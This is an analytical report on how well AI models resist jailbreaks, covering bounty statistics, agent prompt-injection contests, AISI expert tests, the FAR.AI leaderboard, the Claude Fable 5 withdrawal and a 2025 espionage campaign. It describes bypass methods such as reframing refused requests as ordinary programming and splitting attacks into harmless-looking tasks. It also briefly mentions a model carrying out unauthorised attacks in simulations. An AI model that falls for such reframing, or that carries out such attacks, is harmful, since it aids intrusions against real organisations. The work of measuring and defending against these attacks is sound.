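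Participants in the bounty on the version with two classifiers in sequence made 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Perez and Sharma disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bound from that bounty therefore did not apply to the people a developer should worry about most. It also would not cover automated attacks like Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which later got past classifiers that Anthropic had deployed.

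Other differences favour the defender. Anthropic described the prototype's design to participants and told them which of their answers had passed. It later gave bounty participants practice questions with the marking scheme. Most criminals would have none of this help and would risk losing their accounts. So a bound of one per 1,000 hours could be too pessimistic for an amateur and far too optimistic for a well-funded team.

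### Whether only universal jailbreaks should count

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of language models, objects that counting only universal jailbreaks hides partial failures. The prototype bounty, for example, produced no universal jailbreak, but more than 30 of the submitted methods got an answer to the easiest of the ten questions, and four got an answer to the hardest. A method that works on only one question is enough for someone who needs only that answer.

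Anthropic chose this criterion because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs help with nearly all of them. A novice also can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so the help has to be reliable and detailed. Perez and Sharma illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the rate their most successful participant achieved. If a project has ten independent steps that each require a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, it would be close to 100%.

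The argument is sound for a complete novice, but the result depends heavily on how many steps the attacker can't manage alone. By the same formula, a trained chemist stuck on two steps has a 36% chance. The steps also aren't independent or equally hard, and a partial answer may be enough to make progress. The criterion therefore suits the threat it was designed for, an amateur guided through the whole process, but underestimates how much a narrow jailbreak could help an expert.

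It suits cybersecurity even less, because a single answer that reveals a serious flaw in widely used software can do great damage. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks takes this into account. It scores a jailbreak on its breadth, how easily others can obtain it, how much it helps an attacker, and how easily someone can turn it into a working attack. Reviewers can raise the rating if one output is dangerous enough, even when the method behind it is narrow or unreliable.

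The best answer to Willison's objection is to publish partial successes too, as Perez and Sharma do. Their count of high-risk vulnerabilities shows that attackers got answers to most of the questions from every version, including the two with no universal jailbreak. When readers learn only that 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, as with Fable 5, they can't tell whether attackers typically got six answers or none.

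Even with partial successes included, people can disagree about whether an answer was harmful. Soon after Fable 5's release, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. According to Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Graders in a bounty settle such questions by a rule fixed in advance, which is one advantage bounties have over claims on social media.

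### The agent red-teaming challenge

In the largest public contest, every violation counted, however narrow. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models acting as agents in 44 simulated workplaces, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Each agent had written rules and simulated tools, and participants tried to make it break a specific rule, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. They could ask the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules in every scenario that participants tried on it.

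About 3.4% of these attempts succeeded. The paper's average success rate is higher, at 12.7%, because it divides successes by user sessions, and a session can include several attempts. By that measure, the success rate was 27.1% for planted instructions and 5.7% for direct requests.

The 3.4% is the average success rate across all participants' attempts, beginners and experts alike. It depends on who took part and what they tried, but it gives some idea of how much effort an attack takes. The finding that every model broke means only that at least one attempt succeeded. If the 1.8 million attempts were spread evenly over 22 models and 44 scenarios, each combination would get about 1,860. A model that failed once in 400 attempts would then have a 99% chance of failing at least once in any given scenario. That model and one that failed once in ten attempts would both count as broken in every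 scenario.

The result still matters for security because attackers can reuse what works. The organisers collected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that were not in the contest. One attack per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten attacks per scenario the success rate approached 100% for most models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models worked especially well on weaker ones. A model with a low attack success rate in the contest therefore has little protection once somebody has found and shared a working attack.

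*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up contest that separated the models more clearly. It tested 13 models against planted instructions, and in nearly all scenarios the attacker also had to keep the agent's final message from revealing what it had done. All 13 models failed at least once in about 272,000 attempts. But attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts and in 13 of 37 scenarios, while attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and in all 37 scenarios. The stricter rules and smaller number of attempts make it hard to say whether agents had improved since the first contest.

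Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes against each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. This gives some support for assuming a constant rate, but their count includes repeated uses of a trick that somebody had already found, whereas a bounty for universal jailbreaks depends on when someone first finds one. Several of the lines also became steeper at points where participants may have discovered a better trick.

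If an agent read 1,000 hostile messages, attackers would take control of it about five times at Claude Opus 4.5's rate and 85 times at Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Both numbers are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the participants could read the agent's conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

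## Independent expert tests of released models

AISI employs people to attack models as their regular work, whereas volunteers in a public contest can stop whenever they like. Its testers have examined systems from most of the leading developers. They call a jailbreak universal only if it reliably gets forbidden information that is roughly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give.

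### Ten minutes and seven hours

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but some took far more work than others. An expert got one model to answer biological misuse requests in 10 minutes because a public attack still worked on it. For a model released six months later, an expert spent more than seven hours developing a new jailbreak. The 40-fold difference mentioned earlier comes from these two tests.

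Two tests are too few to establish a trend. If effort had kept growing 40-fold every six months, the next model would have taken about 280 hours to jailbreak and the one after that about 11,000, and nothing AISI has published since comes close. AISI also doesn't name the two models or say whether the same company made them. That matters because Davies found large differences between developers at a single point in time, with some companies' recent models taking his team about 30 minutes and others' about five hours.

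Luck may also have played a part. Suppose that an expert finds jailbreaks for a given model at a constant average rate, as in the earlier calculation for bounties. A search that takes seven hours on average will then end within one hour 13% of the time and last more than 21 hours 5% of the time. If the second of two models takes m times as long to break on average, the chance that a single search on it lasts at least r times as long as a single search on the first is

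1 / (1 + r/m)

Seven hours is 42 times as long as ten minutes. If the two models were equally hard to break (m = 1), a ratio of 42 or more would occur only 1 time in 43, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But if the second model were ten times as hard to break, a ratio that large would still occur 19% of the time. The second model was probably much harder to break, but the times are weak evidence that it was about 40 times as hard. The first test also involved little searching, because the expert only had to try a known attack.

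### Strong on biology, weak elsewhere

How well a model resists jailbreaks can depend as much on the kind of request as on the model. Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. Companies had put most of their effort into biology. Some safeguard classifiers cover only one subject, leaving other subjects with little protection beyond refusal training. AISI adds that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to defend, because a strict filter blocks fewer legitimate requests. Coverage can be patchy even within a subject, and testers sometimes got answers to malicious requests without any jailbreak.

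This helps to explain why public claims about jailbreaks seem to contradict each other. A company can truthfully report that its new model held up for hours against experts asking about biology, and somebody on social media can post a real jailbreak of the same model that afternoon, showing rude output or instructions for picking a lock. The long times experts needed are evidence of what developers can achieve on a subject they care about, but not of how the same models handle everything else.

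### The tests of 2026

In February 2026, AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack described earlier. The attack was cheap, but it triggered a very large number of classifier flags, which account-level monitoring could detect.

AISI's later results come mostly from cybersecurity. In April, its experts took about six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak elicited prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks where the model acts as an agent.

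For GPT-5.6, which came out in July, AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds. AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI changed the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. By OpenAI's account, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round, often within hours. Some kept working through long tasks such as finding security flaws and writing code to exploit them, and the model seemed to stay as capable as before on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected more testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI has little reason to exaggerate this weakness in its own product, so its account is probably reliable, although it gives no exact times.

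OpenAI had also searched for universal jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on AI chips. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With the safeguards switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83% of the tasks, almost as many as without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10%, and after OpenAI's fixes it solved none. The two efforts used different measures, but AISI's experts seem to have got further in hours than the automated search did.

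| Model | Requests | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model in AISI's pair | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Later model in AISI's pair | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| Model described by Davies | Biology | About 5 hours |
| Same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours |

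In the last column, the long times from 2025 are for biology, while the 2026 tests are for cybersecurity, where developers want to allow a lot of legitimate work that looks like an attack. The column therefore doesn't show that progress stopped in 2025. If cyber requests were among the ones that took ten minutes in 2025, six hours would be a big improvement. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether progress continued, because AISI hasn't published a time for the same subject on successive models from one developer.

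There is less outside evidence on the newest models. AISI's blog lists no test of misuse safeguards for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Its September 2026 post on Astra is about unauthorised attacks that the model carried out in simulations, which is a different problem from jailbreaking. But the blog isn't a complete record, since the GPT-5.6 results appeared in OpenAI's system card.

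The main evidence on how Astra handles jailbreaks comes from OpenAI. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. The size of such a gap depends on where the attacks came from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar set of tests that used attacks designed to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. Half of the attacks came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes Astra's high refusal rates more convincing. The system card also reports gains against attackers that adapt over several turns. These results are encouraging, but they come from the company that sells the model and leave out the production classifiers, so they can't replace a test by AISI.

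### What an hour of expert time measures

Expert time is how long particular people took to get their first success, which depends on what they already knew and what the developer let them see. Davies himself calls it "a pretty rough metric".

The time an expert takes to break a model does not include preparation. An expert who breaks a model in ten minutes with a public attack is using work that may have taken someone else weeks. AISI's testers also have two years of practice, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, so a model that takes six hours to break in 2026 may be better defended than one that took six hours in 2025.

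Access lowers the figure because a tester who can see which classifier blocked a message, and why, can fix the message without having to guess as an outsider would. Besides the "grey box" access described earlier, AISI's testers had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies for GPT-5.6. In earlier work on biology safeguards, OpenAI also gave AISI unreleased prototypes and versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and switched off certain defences and enforcement so that testers could attack one part at a time.

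It's hard to say how much time this access saves without running the same test with and without it. It could save a little or most of the search. Attacks can also transfer, so a jailbreak that testers found more easily with inside information may work just as well, and be just as dangerous, when used by someone who has none.

AISI's standard pushes the figure up because it counts only strong jailbreaks that work across many requests. An attacker who needs one answer can stop much sooner. A few hours of testing also don't show what a hostile government could do with a large team and a year to work. The six hours a skilled tester needed on one occasion would therefore be a poor basis for predicting when a criminal will succeed.

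### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Expert time is also hard to compare across developers, because different people test different models under different arrangements. FAR.AI, an AI security nonprofit, tried to solve this by running the same attacks on every model. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. For example, some disguise a request as part of another document, and others encode it. The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks.

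The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They ran all 1,500 through the companies' ordinary programming interfaces, with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they tested in three stages:

- They first tried each combination on eight requests in each of five subjects, and kept it for a subject if at least four worked.
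- They tried the survivors on 24 new requests in the subject and again kept those that worked on at least half.
- They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the subject. A combination that worked on at least 75% of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost to find one by random search |
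|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Estimated at over $14,200 |

Testers also found no universal jailbreaks for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the security company F5's own monthly ranking (2026), Claude Fable 5 likewise entered at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

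The $58 is the total cost of the random search on Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The $14,200 is an estimate of what the same kind of search would cost, not what FAR.AI spent. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the rule used earlier for bounties gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on the share that do. An attacker who draws combinations at random would therefore have to test at least 333 on average, though a lucky attacker could pay much less. At a rate of 3 in 1,000, there is a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within the first 100 combinations.

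The dollar figures are rough. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24 for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, the lowest figure for any subject. Timm and colleagues also calculated what an attacker would pay to find and confirm a single jailbreak, adjusting for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. That method puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $102 to $206 in the four subjects where random search found any jailbreaks, and cyberattacks are the most expensive of the four. The order of the models stayed the same whatever settings the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the prices.

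#### Missed jailbreaks in biology

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four main models, including the two weak ones. Expert-chosen combinations had found ten on the older Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, even though Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 in the other subjects. This fits AISI's finding that developers defend biology first.

Some of the zeros for biology may come from errors by the automated judge. When people checked 600 replies by hand, they found that the judge had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but had missed 23.6% of the successful ones, and 33% of those in biology. By the earlier formula for judge errors, an attack that worked on every biology request would then score only about 67% and miss the 75% threshold. In practice, the judge probably misses fewer replies from very effective attacks, because it missed 27%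 of successes on explosives and the tests still found universal jailbreaks there. Even so, the biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are weaker evidence of good defences than they look.

The same problem is unlikely to explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers checked 100 replies from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successful jailbreaks that the judge had missed. They didn't repeat this check on the newer models.

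#### Whether the weaker developers could catch up

FAR.AI concludes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that the weaker developers could fix these problems with defences their competitors already use. That seems right for attacks of this kind, since two companies blocked all 1,500 combinations. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, ahead of Claude Opus 5, which suggests that a developer can improve quickly, at least on F5's tests.

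The leaderboard doesn't measure how much the protection hinders legitimate users. OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but also interfere with some harmless work. Anthropic also accepted more refusals of harmless requests for Claude Fable 5. Competitors could probably match these results, but they may have to frustrate some customers by refusing more harmless requests.

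### How GPT-5.6 Sol held in one test and fell in another

GPT-5.6 Sol stopped every attack in FAR.AI's test, yet AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round. Similarly, FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5, but AISI's found one in about six hours. The most important difference between the tests is that FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance, while AISI's testers could see what blocked an attempt and change their approach. Some of FAR.AI's attacks included a second message, but its wording was fixed too, so no attack could respond to a refusal. Timm and colleagues left out methods that learn from the target's replies because running them on so many requests would have cost too much, and they acknowledge that fixed attacks tend to stall against the best-defended models.

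AISI's testers also had inside information about the safeguards and spent hours on each successful attack. FAR.AI used ordinary access and spent a few dollars per combination. Even its expert chose combinations in advance, without tailoring them to any model.

AISI's reported findings on GPT-5.6 are all about cybersecurity, so they don't conflict with FAR.AI's zeros for chemical, biological and other weapons. On cybersecurity, FAR.AI scored written replies in a chat, while some of AISI's jailbreaks worked during long tasks where the model acted as an agent. FAR.AI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol later, in the week after its launch, by which time OpenAI had already worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported.

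FAR.AI doesn't treat its zeros as proof of security. In 2025, its red team found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with both companies to fix them, according to *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). Five days after the leaderboard came out, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that the safeguards of frontier developers "are not robust". Gleave runs FAR.AI and helped write the leaderboard report. The statement is consistent with the leaderboard results, because a model can resist 1,500 well-known kinds of attack and still be jailbroken by a specialist who studies it.

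### Why the cheapest attack may cost less

A search that finds a jailbreak shows that breaking the model costs no more than the search did. It can't show that nobody could do it for less. Write C for the average cost of one particular method of attack, and C* for the average cost of the best method available to the same attacker. Then

C* ≤ C

An attacker who has FAR.AI's tools would therefore pay at most about $58 on average to break Grok 4.5, and the same study gives good reason to think the cost is lower. On Grok 4.5, an attacker would have to try about 16 random combinations to find one that is universal in at least one subject, but only one or two from the expert's list. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacker would have to try about 56 random combinations or about two from the list.

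An attacker who runs every combination through a full test would pay an estimated $6,200 to find a universal cyber jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Screening each combination on eight requests first would cut that to $581, with the same model and the same attacks.

The estimate for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is instead a lower bound on the cost of random search, so C is at least $14,200. C* can be anything up to C, so another method could still cost $500. Similarly, AISI showed that six hours of expert time were enough to break GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, but another expert might have needed only one.

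The inequality holds only if both costs cover the same things. FAR.AI's prices cover the use of the models but not the labour of building the toolkit, and they apply only if the company doesn't close the attacker's account. The $58 figure understates the cost for someone starting from nothing and overstates it for someone who can copy a working jailbreak.

### Open-weight and closed models

These prices and hours apply to models that run on a company's own servers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are much harder to defend. AISI notes that users can remove the refusal training and switch off any separate classifiers, and that the developer can't patch copies people have already downloaded.

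AISI's experts broke open-weight models much faster than the best-defended closed ones. Keeping a model closed gives its developer the chance to defend it, but the experts broke some closed models about as quickly as open-weight ones, either because the developer had weak safeguards or because the requests were outside the subjects the safeguards covered.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is one defence that people can't simply switch off. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well on open-weight protein models and largely preserved their other abilities, but that further training might undo it. O'Brien and colleagues had found more lasting protection in language models, so how long the protection lasts may depend on the kind of model and how much effort an attacker puts into retraining it.

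Open-weight models also limit how much misuse a robust closed model can prevent. An attacker who can't break the closed model can use a somewhat less capable open one instead. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

On those figures, even perfect safeguards on a new closed model would keep its level of cyber skill from attackers for only about half a year. AISI calls this kind of delay an "adaptation buffer", because defenders can use it to fix vulnerable software and prepare in other ways. If they do, a safeguard that lasts six months may be very valuable. Making it last two years would add much less benefit, unless open models fall further behind or their developers find a way to prevent their misuse.

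## Jailbreaks of models in public use

Two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. By the following evening, Anthropic had switched the model off for every customer. A hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 did much more harm, but no government ordered a model off the market in response. Reactions to jailbreaks can differ this much when people have no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

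### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anyone who could fully remove Fable 5's safeguards would have access to the same abilities.

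On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the bypass, according to press reports summarised in TuttoTech's *Sarebbe stato il CEO di Amazon a portare il caso Fable 5* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. A source cited in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon did not publicly confirm that it had tested the model, but Anthropic later confirmed the finding and reviewed it with Amazon.

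Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had three calls with senior officials the next day and argued that the bypass was narrow. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that he refused. But a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true, since nobody could have retrained and tested a classifier in 90 minutes.

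The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

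More than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the order, Techzine reported. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July.

### How serious the bypass was

Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and says she was the only outside expert to read it. She explains, as quoted in Willison (2026), that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it did closely related work when the researchers presented the task as ordinary programming. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

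Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave weaker models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

Moussouris thinks the government overreacted. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she says the researchers asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask an AI model. A second article in Fortune (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but believes Fable 5's value to defenders outweighs the risk. Her reading of the report supports Anthropic's, but Anthropic chose her as the reviewer and ran the comparison with other models itself.

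According to Techzine, Moussouris also denies that this was a jailbreak. By the usual definition it was one, because Fable 5 refused a request and then gave much the same help when the wording changed. Anthropic answers that the bypass got through only the classifiers' safety margin, where requests are probably harmless. That is convincing for the flaws the model found, since other models could find them too. It is less convincing for the exploit, because Anthropic's later list of what the classifiers should stop classes exploit development as high-risk, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. One exploit that Haiku 4.5 could also write is of little use to an attacker, but it suggests that the classifiers missed something they were built to catch.

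More importantly, the Amazon test can't show whether the same change of wording would have led Fable 5 to a dangerous flaw that no other model could find, because weaker models could find all the flaws in the test. Anthropic is right that the report revealed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, but it wasn't a good test for such an ability.

The government may have known more than it disclosed. TuttoTech cites a Politico report that at least five other companies sent similar warnings. If any of them described something worse, the order would be easier to defend. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. It also said that nobody had shown it a bypass of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result.

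Claims on social media, such as the disputed one described earlier, are weaker evidence than either of these. The confirmed finding is the Amazon bypass. The company that found it, the developer and an outside reader broadly agree about what the model did. No universal jailbreak of Fable 5 has been confirmed. An external bounty of more than 1,000 hours did not produce one, and the model also withstood the July tests described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

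Anthropic's best argument against the standard the government applied is that recalling models over a single narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments". AISI's record of universal jailbreaks, which are much worse than narrow ones, supports this. A recall therefore needs a better reason than the existence of a jailbreak, such as evidence that the jailbreak gives attackers something dangerous they couldn't get elsewhere.

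### The patch and its cost

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. If Anthropic's account is correct, the department's own testers thought well of the old safeguards, which the department had considered too weak.

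The 99% figure measures how well a classifier stops the technique it was built to stop. Tests by Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence can do very well against known attacks and still fail against one designed to beat it. A persistent attacker might eventually get through even with the known technique, unless account-level monitoring stopped the attempts first.

Anthropic says the patch's new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. Users had already complained that the original safeguards were too broad. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8.

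That fallback is odd here, because Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. A user blocked by the new classifier may get much the same help from the older model. The patch probably did little to stop attackers from finding flaws of this kind, and it made Fable 5 less useful to programmers. The patch would matter more if the same wording could also have unlocked abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

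Being able to patch more serious jailbreaks is one of the main advantages of a closed model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. Anthropic has since opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have also shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks with each other, according to the forum's *Progress Update*.

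A criminal with a working jailbreak won't report it, so the developer has to detect the misuse on its own. Partly for this reason, Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, even though some customers dislike the policy. Stored conversations let investigators trace a jailbreak they missed at the time and see who else used it.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations around the world. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the attackers.

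The attackers avoided refusals by splitting the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and by claiming that the work was legitimate security testing. Claude then explored the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its busiest, the system made thousands of requests, often several per second.

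The model sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. These errors slowed the operation but did not prevent the break-ins.

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days working out how large the operation was. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later expanded its detection systems and developed better classifiers for this kind of activity. Monitoring caught the attackers only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. The earlier calculations about bans assumed that each failed attempt gives the developer a chance to spot the attacker. Here the model answered most of the requests, so there may have been few refusals to notice.

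Outsiders can't check much of this account, because Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could look for. The basic claim that attackers misused Claude is credible, since the company had little reason to invent a failure of its safeguards. The estimate of 80% to 90% deserves more caution, because Anthropic had some reason to emphasise its model's skill and its own detective work.

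Other threat reports describe similar methods. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its models had refused openly malicious requests from some malware developers, who then asked for pieces of code that looked harmless and probably assembled them elsewhere. The attackers in these cases mostly hid what the work was for, and neither company's account mentions anything like adversarial suffixes or thousands of random changes to a request.

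A request presented as security testing may come from a spy or from someone the target hired, and the wording can be the same. The Amazon researchers' requests were ambiguous in a similar way. Anthropic says the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in who is doing the work and with whose permission, which a classifier can't reliably infer from text. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block penetration testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users. If the classifiers work as intended, they would obstruct a campaign like the one in 2025, but they also turn away professional penetration testers.

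### Why threat reports give no success rate

Threat reports describe only misuse that a developer detected and chose to publish, so they give neither the number of successes nor the number of attempts. Write S for the number of successful cases of misuse, A for the number of attempts and d for the share of successes that end up in a report. Then

reported cases = d × S, while success rate = S / A

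Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts to jailbreak a company's model, and the company reports ten successes. If it detects and reports half of all successes, there were about 20, a success rate of 0.02%. If it reports only 1% of them, there were about 1,000, a success rate of 1%. The number of attempts is just as uncertain, because companies rarely publish a count of people who tried to misuse a model and gave up after a few refusals. An increase in reported cases could therefore mean that attackers are succeeding more often, that more people are trying, or that the company has improved its monitoring.

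In the espionage campaign, the attackers broke into a small number of about 30 targets. That result mostly reflects how well the targets' own defences held up once Claude was already helping the attackers. It doesn't measure how often people who try to misuse Claude get past its safeguards.

Threat reports also probably overrepresent large operations. Thousands of requests at several per second are easy to notice, but someone who needs two careful answers about one piece of software may never attract attention, and nobody monitors a downloaded model at all.

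A developer could estimate part of what is missing by having red-teamers carry out realistic misuse through ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring team. If the team caught 30 of 100 operations, that would give a rough value for d, at least for attackers who behave like the red-teamers. Even without a rate, the 2025 campaign shows that a capable group can get past a commercial model's safeguards and use it in real attacks.

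### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum has since released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope*. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Forum will take comments on the draft until 21 December 2026.

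| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to guide it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
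| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, special access or special equipment to find | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood. The framework adds the scores to get a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how low or high the rating can go.

Without that limit, simply adding the scores would give strange results. A widely known trick might let any novice use a model for several kinds of attack that free tools already do just as well. It would score 0 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other three measures, a total of 9 out of 12, although blocking it would take almost nothing away from attackers. A secret, difficult jailbreak that released a model's full ability to attack one particular system would score 3 for capability gain and 0 on the other measures, a total of only 3, even though it could give a capable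 group something it had no other way to get.

The comparison with existing tools also means that a rating can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic's draft scale illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have been severe. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain, and on Anthropic's scale no further scoring follows a zero.

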